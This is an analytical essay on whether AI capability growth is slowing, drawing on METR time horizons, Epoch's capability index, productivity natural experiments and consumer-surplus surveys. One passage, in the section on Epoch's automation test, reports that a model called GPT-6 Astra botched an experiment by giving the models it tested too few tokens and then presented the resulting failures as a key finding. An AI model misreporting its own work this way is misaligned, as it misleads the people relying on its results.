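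Longer tasks are hard to make. METR's current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed timed attempts on only five of them. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For a 100-hour task, that would take ten working weeks of combined effort, and a failed attempt would yield no completion time. The task must also be one connected piece of work with a result that a computer can score. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

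Even if METR found such tasks, the tasks might not continue the old scale. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty for AI might rise steeply with the time humans need, or it might hardly rise, as happens between 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon of 200 hours could then mean much more or much less progress than readers would infer from the number.

### Choosing between the two scales

The ECI covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do, including mathematics, factual knowledge, chess puzzles and office work. METR's tasks measure whether a model can carry out a technical project without help, which matters for both jobs and safety.

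Time horizons are easier to explain than ECI scores. An employer can picture a five-hour programming task, but an ECI of 155 means little until someone converts it into expected scores on familiar tests. The two measures can also be linked. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, and that the horizon doubled with each additional 0.19 units on their capability scale. Epoch AI has since included METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the scales is no longer fully independent evidence.

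The ECI is better protected against saturation because Epoch AI can add any hard benchmark that enough existing models have been tested on, without measuring how long people take to complete it. The scale has so far only been tested over a few years, since Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 for lack of data. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called this exclusion a mistake, arguing that extending the scale back through older, saturated tests would show whether it can also be extended forward.

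The index still depends on a supply of tests that are difficult for the best models. If a model gets nearly full marks on every test, its scores show that its capability is above the level of the hardest tests, but not how far above. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model with adjusted scores above 90% on all but three of its tests would get no ECI.

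## Has capability growth slowed?

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they expected it to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It nearly did when measured by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI introduced the three models in May 2020, March 2023 and August 2025, so the horizon doubled every 6.5 months on average between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

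Few ordinary benchmarks can measure all three models, because models were already scoring near the maximum on those that showed GPT-4's advance, such as MMLU, before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI therefore chose well-known tests from each period, especially ones on which the older model struggled, and found dramatic gains both times. Tests chosen this way tend to show large gains because the older model scores near the bottom. The results are good evidence that both advances were large, but not good evidence of which was larger.

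The 25-fold figure is also uncertain. METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about 4 minutes, which would make the gain more than fifty-fold. METR did not re-estimate models from before 2023, so there is no revised figure for the first gain to compare with this one. The second gain may also overstate progress, because much of it fell between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The second advance may have been somewhat smaller or larger than the first, but neither version of the data fits a stall after GPT-4.

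### One large gain in ten small steps

Nine models held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data as of September 2026.

| Record-holder | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
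| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 1.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, but the record rose between them in ten steps averaging 2.4 points. On a test with the same slope as WeirdML and a difficulty halfway between the two models, GPT-4 would score 28% and GPT-5 would score 72%, with the ten steps averaging 4.4 percentage points. A reviewer who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw about an eighth of the total gain. A user who switched directly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gained 21 points, but only when GPT-5 was using its reasoning, because the index uses each model's best settings.

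The table also explains some of the early pessimism. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the longest run of any model on the index. The first model to pass it led by far less than the margin of error. People who wrote in early 2024 that they had seen only marginal improvement since GPT-4 were right. The "wall" headlines of November 2024 were less well timed, because they appeared between the two largest gains in the table.

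### The record up to December 2026

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to scores available on 1 September 2026. Extending this trend to mid-November predicts a best score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable's score was above the trend but at the edge of the range consistent with it. Scores for leading models have typically been uncertain by about three points either way, so a single release can't establish that growth has sped up again. The speed-up is clearer over a longer period, since the 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months and the next 24, from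 GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, took 15.

METR's latest estimates support the same conclusion. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

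For comparison, METR's original data showed a doubling every seven months or so from 2019 to 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split off the later years:

| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original data, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
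| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates cover overlapping periods and use different sets of tasks, so the last row doesn't show that growth sped up during 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, had already put growth at tenfold a year.

The growth rate is also more dependable than the horizons themselves. METR's calculation does not use release dates, so the exponential trend is a finding, not an assumption. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human working times. An error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the trend line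 on a logarithmic chart sits too high but keeps its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose short times would make recent horizons look too short and growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Forecasts provide another check. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Extrapolating the older trend alone gave slightly less than 20. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of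 the January range, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

Both scales lean towards software and mathematics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent matched that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success over thirteen months.

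In mathematics, models have gone from solving competition problems to solving famous open ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though credit for the method is disputed. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

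### The case for a slowdown

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still argue, as Newport did, that pretraining no longer brings the broad gains it brought up to GPT-4. Companies now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and benchmark designers prefer such answers too. Benchmark scores would then rise fastest where training works best, while abilities that are hard to check would stay where they were.

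The first part of this argument has some support. Greenblatt had thought larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Several companies trained models with much more computation than was used for GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. GPT-4.5, the last model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, which was two months older.

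The same series fits poorly with the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains by then. The best non-reasoning score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Better post-training probably accounts for part of that rise, and the scores don't separate its effect from that of pretraining. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data cannot show what pretraining has contributed since.

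Diminishing returns from one method slow overall progress only if nothing replaces it. A better argument for a slowdown is that the replacement, reinforcement learning, will soon run into the same limit. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training computation, the company can increase it tenfold by using 9% more computation in total. When it takes up half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much total computation. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures showed no sign of this, but the predicted period doesn't end for another year.

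The claim that gains are concentrated in checkable work has better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and compared how well each predicted later scores. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed steady growth with no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. But there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a real speed-up could have gone undetected.

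METR's new judgment tasks also suggest that models' abilities are uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On Arena, the share of votes rejecting both leading models' answers has fallen less for medicine, finance and law than for software, which fits this pattern.

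The Remote Labor Index is the main evidence that gains from training on checkable tasks have also carried over to some work that is hard to check. AI systems' scores on it rose from almost nothing to 41% in about a year, even though no computer program decides whether a freelance project is as good as a professional's. The mathematical results aren't evidence of this carry-over, because a computer can check a proof, but they show how much the abilities favoured by such training have improved.

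Abilities that have stayed flat are harder to find. Most of the examples are low scores from a single date. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and found that they struggled. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. METR's judgment tasks are also new. Models that fail these tests today may still do much better on them than models from a year ago would, and nobody can tell without testing the older models. That would be cheap while the older models are still available.

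Records from inside AI companies come closer to measuring change over time on ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If agents succeed at about half of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is less than a tenth of the working week in METR's update.

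The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted models' ECI scores into the horizons METR would be expected to find. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

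Some of the difference in level may come from tasks that no agent could finish, for example because they require a system it can't access. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. With the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, this alone would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter. But it would not make the horizon grow more slowly unless the share of impossible tasks was increasing. Slow growth on real work is therefore the more serious part of Naam's case. However, the data cover only four months, and growth that falls short of an extrapolation has not necessarily slowed. Showing a slowdown would require earlier internal figures, which nobody has published.

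### The same progress in different units

Whether capability growth is slowing depends on the unit used to measure the gains. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the time horizon doubles each time. The last two columns below use METR's formula, again with the slope for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the first model | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 64-hour task |
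|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 70% | 8% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 78% | 11% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 89% | 22% |

Progress across the same four models can be correctly described as accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on how it is measured. In hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. In doublings, a logarithmic scale, it is steady. The success rate on short tasks rises by 8, then 6, then 5 percentage points, so someone who gives the models only short tasks will see progress slow down. Someone who gives them very long tasks will see it speed up, with gains of 3, 5 and 6 points.

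To tell whether capability growth has slowed, we would need a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no such unit. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Someone who gets six answers right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but hardly 50% better.

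Lewis shows that measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions, even though hours look more objective than test scores. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids that result. Lewis also argues that the time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady rise in ability would show up as an exponential rise in the horizon. But the main argument for using logarithms is that the results seem more sensible, and other people's intuitions may differ.

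The ECI has the same problem because the spacing of its scores depends on the assumed shape of its curves. A different shape would probably not change the spacing much overall, but it could easily change whether one year's progress appears slightly slower than the last.

### Claims that survive a change of unit

The best models of November 2026 score higher than GPT-5 on the ECI and on METR's tasks. Rescaling those measures cannot reverse that order, as long as the new scale still places better models above worse ones. So the claim that capability has stopped growing is false for the abilities these tests cover. Solved problems are evidence of progress that doesn't depend on a scale. For example, the Navier–Stokes problem was open when GPT-5 came out and has since been solved.

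A forecast with a date, such as that models will pass a 24-hour horizon on METR's tasks by December, is also right or wrong regardless of whether the chart shows hours or logarithms. The claim that models are "ahead of the trend" is less secure because it depends on the scale on which the forecaster drew a straight line. Someone who extended a straight line from 2025 in hours would have predicted much shorter horizons for 2026 than someone who did so in logarithms.

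Changing the unit can make a gradual acceleration disappear, as the table of four models shows, but no smooth change of unit, such as taking logarithms, can remove a sudden one. If scores grow at 6 points a year just before some date and 14 just after, rescaling multiplies both rates by the same number at that point, so the second remains 2.3 times the first. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 would therefore survive rescaling if it really was sudden, but several curves without a sudden break fitted the data almost as well.

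Lewis suggests that the speed-up may instead come from a change in the benchmarks in 2024. Many new ones appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and their scores rise on average about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as those of older benchmarks. METR's tasks have a similar transition, from a set of very short actions to longer projects. Models passed both transitions at about the time that reasoning models arrived. If Lewis is right, both scales may show a speed-up because they share a measurement flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a transition, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML tests something companies did not train for, and the evidence so far doesn't establish which explanation is right. Giving models from before and after 2024 a set of old and new tasks with equally steep curves could settle the question.

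A general claim that AI is progressing half as fast as it used to, or twice as fast, can't be supported without a unit of measurement. Lewis recommends asking narrower questions whose answers have units, such as how many security incidents AI has caused. For progress as a whole, he thinks money may be the least bad measure. The price people will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

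## Do higher scores bring users more finished work or more value?

A better model is useful if people finish more work with it, finish sooner or do the work better. Test scores don't show this. Comparing the users of two models doesn't show it either, because people who pick the newest model may be better programmers or may save it for their hardest jobs. In June 2026 the US government unintentionally made a cleaner comparison possible by taking a leading model away from its users for 19 days.

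### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, an export control directive forced the company to suspend the model for every customer until 1 July. The best Claude model still available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment, since an outside event changed the model while the people and projects stayed the same.

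Hua examined pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A pull request proposes a change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change. Claude Code can add a line that names the model used, so Hua could follow 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Of the labelled pull requests from the 297 Fable 5 users, 82% named Fable 5 before the suspension, less than 1% during it and 27% afterwards. During the suspension, 75% named Opus 4.8.

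The analysis used the regression

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + error

Y is 1 if a pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. A constant for each developer, α, removes lasting differences between developers, and a constant for each calendar day, γ, removes anything that affected everyone on that day. The P terms mark the Fable users' pull requests before the model's release (P₀), during its first three days (P₁) and after its return (P₃). The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of access to Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

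Access raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers with access used Fable 5 for only about half of their labelled pull requests. Adjusting for this gives an increase of 2.7 points for pull requests that used it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. As a check, Hua compared two periods when nobody had Fable 5, the weeks before the release and the suspension, and found a difference of −2.6 points. This could be chance, but it is larger in size than the main result of 1.4 points, so small differences between periods are hard to interpret.

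In five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026, the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the share of work merged within a week did not clearly change (−0.9 percentage points, −1.9 to +0.2).

The natural experiment avoids a bias in simpler comparisons. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for those naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming the higher-scoring Fable 5. When Hua compared only the same developer's work on the same project, the difference fell to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant. The rest of the difference came largely from which developers used each model and on which projects.

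### What merging can measure

The share of pull requests that get merged also has a ceiling effect. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only 5.5 points. Among these developers, 84% had every pull request merged.

A merge is also weak evidence that anyone else approved of the code. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study and found that the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished. A developer with a weaker model might reach that point only after an afternoon of fixing its mistakes, and the merge rate would not reflect that extra time.

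Hua therefore looked at other outcomes with more room to change:

| Outcome | Typical level | Change after an upgrade (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | 95% | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 78% | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Failed an automated check | 19% | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Pull requests merged per week | no maximum | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

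The automated checks are the most informative of these measures because they test the code itself and left room for improvement: one pull request in five failed at least one check. If the new models had written much more reliable code, failures should have fallen. The ceiling therefore can't explain the whole result, although developers may have fixed many mistakes before opening the pull request.

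The suspension alone does not rule out a large gain in reliability. Hua concludes that access to Fable 5 could have raised the merge rate by at most about 4 points, but only about 8% of the Fable users' pull requests were still unmerged after a week during the suspension, so a 4-point rise would have halved that share. The upgrade data seem to put the limit at 0.2 points, but that assumes merge rates would otherwise have stayed the same. Subtracting the change among developers who did not switch raises the limit to 0.9 points, or 2.5 points when every developer counts equally.

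The weekly count rules out a rise of more than about 10% for an average upgrade, but small gains compound. Someone who gained 2.4% at each of the five upgrades from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 would finish 13% more per week, and someone who gained 10.2% each time would finish 62% more. The count also doesn't measure the size of each change. Pull requests naming Fable 5 altered about 16% more lines than the same developers' other pull requests, but the interval runs from −9% to +48%.

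The analysis also relies on labels that most pull requests lack. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description, where Hua could search for it. During the suspension, only 7% of the Fable users' pull requests carried any Claude label. If these users moved their hardest work to another company's agent when they lost Fable 5, the labelled pull requests would not show the loss. Hua repeated the analysis on all their pull requests and again found almost no change (+0.5 points), but Fable 5 had produced so few of them that a real effect would have been diluted.

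Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Pull request descriptions did not get longer after an upgrade, and the share of pull requests that added new features did not clearly change. If so, this is another case of easy tasks hiding progress. Developers would not have found a use for the extra capability within a week, but it could still be valuable.

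### More code but few more releases

Agents can produce far more code without producing much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Commits, which are individual saved changes to a project's code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they had autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The study also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

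They explain the pattern by weak links. Releasing software also requires human work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result, and this work limits output when coding speeds up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. The standard economic formula for this, with equal importance for both, is

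output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of coding and H is the amount of other human work, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Doubling coding from there would add about 1%, whereas 10% more human work would add more than 9%. Even with unlimited coding, output would rise by at most 26%.

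The equal weights are only an illustration, and the formula holds human work fixed. If agents free half of a developer's day and the developer spends it on planning and review, output can rise much further. A better model could also take over some of the human steps. The 30% is therefore not a permanent limit. Some of it may also reflect busy periods that would have happened anyway, because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

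A company that uses AI for almost everything might gain more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what the company's researchers get done. This calculation, which others at METR dispute, assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

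### Developers who felt faster

Several randomised trials have compared having AI with not having it, which is a bigger change than an upgrade. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. An early assistant that suggested code increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

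METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. Sixteen of them listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The tools in that trial are long out of date, but it is still relevant that experts working on familiar code misjudged even the direction of the effect. Users who feel that a new model has changed nothing could be just as wrong.

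METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, and Bowley warns against reading the 18% reduction in time as an 18% boost.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they might have to do them unaided. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Such tasks would have shown the largest gains. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, and its progress report from the same month says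 that recent models bring "material acceleration".

The reluctance is evidence that AI had become more valuable to these developers. Some turned down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so AI was not the only reason. People may also prefer a tool because it spares them tedious work, even if it saves no time.

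### Almost good enough

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from professional tasks other than programming. On OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, experts in February 2026 rated the best model's output as good as a professional's or better in 74% of cases. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the model has to find relevant files among irrelevant ones. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, though scores have since risen steeply.

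All three tests give the model one set of instructions and grade the result. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and assume that a worker knows how the company operates. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even full marks would not mean AI could replace these workers. They expect people to delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI judged AI models by the standards it applies to its own employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a person would have to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures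 as a key finding about the models. A manager who missed the mistake would have been worse off than with no experiment. The newer models that Hong tested in November also did not meet Epoch's standards.

AI's work can improve and still be useless if it falls below the user's standard. When Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested AI on a researcher's tasks early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first but had so many faults that Ho would rather have started again. An article with half as many faults might have saved no time either. AI did meet the standard on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

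### When delegating starts to pay

The time a user saves by handing over a task is, on average,

time saved = p × T − c

Here p is the model's chance of success, T is the time the user would have needed to do the task, and c is the time the user spends instructing the model and checking the result. If p × T is less than c, the user is better off doing the task without the model.

Suppose someone has ten everyday tasks and one hard task each week. Each everyday task takes 30 minutes by hand or 5 minutes to delegate, and the hard task takes eight hours by hand or two hours to delegate. The table uses the exam formula again, with a difficulty of 0 for the everyday tasks and 6 for the hard one.

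| Ability | Hours saved on everyday tasks | Hours saved on the hard task | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 0 (not delegated) | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 10.1 |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The first increase saves this user less than half an hour a week, the next saves almost four hours, and the last saves about 20 minutes. A user without the hard task would gain almost nothing after ability 5. The benefit can therefore flatten while capability keeps rising, then jump when a new kind of task becomes worth delegating. The example assumes that the user recognises every failure. Missed failures would lower the gains and move the jump to a higher ability.

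Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark therefore covers only fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and finance. This is a sensible way to find where extra capability is valuable, but the results will overstate its value to the average user.

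Hua's upgrade study could easily have missed such a jump. It compared one week before each upgrade with one week after, and people need time to discover what else they can delegate. A better test would follow developers for several months and record which tasks they delegate for the first time.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Counts of finished work leave out people who use a chatbot for recipes, letters or advice. Economists can measure the value of these uses as consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its price. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a free chatbot, the surplus is $30 a month, which GDP does not count.

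Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted the curve

log-odds of accepting = α + β × ln(offer)

The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals exp(−α/β). The average valuation is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer, up to $500. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve gives the annual surplus.

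| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) By these medians, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for less than $4 in 2025, and for about $11 or less in 2026. The averages are much higher because a minority values AI very highly, so the total value can be large even if the typical user is indifferent. In March 2026, 12% refused even $500. Although the calculation treats their valuations as exactly $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. In an earlier survey presented by Collis, 44% of users would take $1 over a month of AI tools, while 12% would refuse $400.

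Frequent users valued AI most, and people who used it at work or for technical help valued it more than similar users who did not. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that most people see them as close substitutes.

Of the $56 billion rise in surplus, about $31 billion came from higher valuations and $19 billion from additional users. Another $5 billion came from the two combined, since the new users also had the higher average valuation. Better models may explain part of the rise, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, but people may also have built AI into their habits and jobs.

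Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a third survey, from July 2026. Total surplus reached $183 billion, but only because there were more users. The average valuation fell slightly after March, even though Anthropic alone released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between April and June. Value may have stood still while capability rose, but a slight fall between two surveys of about 2,000 people could also be chance. New users may also value AI less than existing ones. If 100 users value it at $125 and ten new users value it at $60, the average drops to $119 even though no existing user values it less.

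The survey offers were also hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would actually take. People also usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the $500 limit lowered the average, and the estimates leave out effects on other people. Revenue is still a poor guide to what AI is worth to its users. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, about an eighth of the estimated surplus in the US alone.

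These figures come from asking people about losing AI altogether, so they don't measure the value of an upgrade. Someone who would want $100 to give up ChatGPT for a month might be willing to use last year's version for that month without being paid. To measure the value of recent progress, researchers could offer people money to go back to an older model, and actually switch the model for some of those who accept.

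## How do economic statisticians adjust prices for quality?

If a new laptop costs 10% more than last year's and is twice as fast, the price increase alone doesn't show whether laptops have become more expensive. A price index should track the cost of the same thing over time, so statisticians must estimate how much of a price difference is due to better quality. They can use the same method to estimate how much more quality the same money buys, which is one way to measure progress.

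### The price of light

People buy lamps and candles for their light, which can be measured in lumen-hours. A lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour, and a traditional 60-watt bulb gives off 860 lumens. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus compared the price of light itself with traditional price indexes and found that the indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800.

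The efficiency figures that HumanProgress takes from this research help explain the error:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
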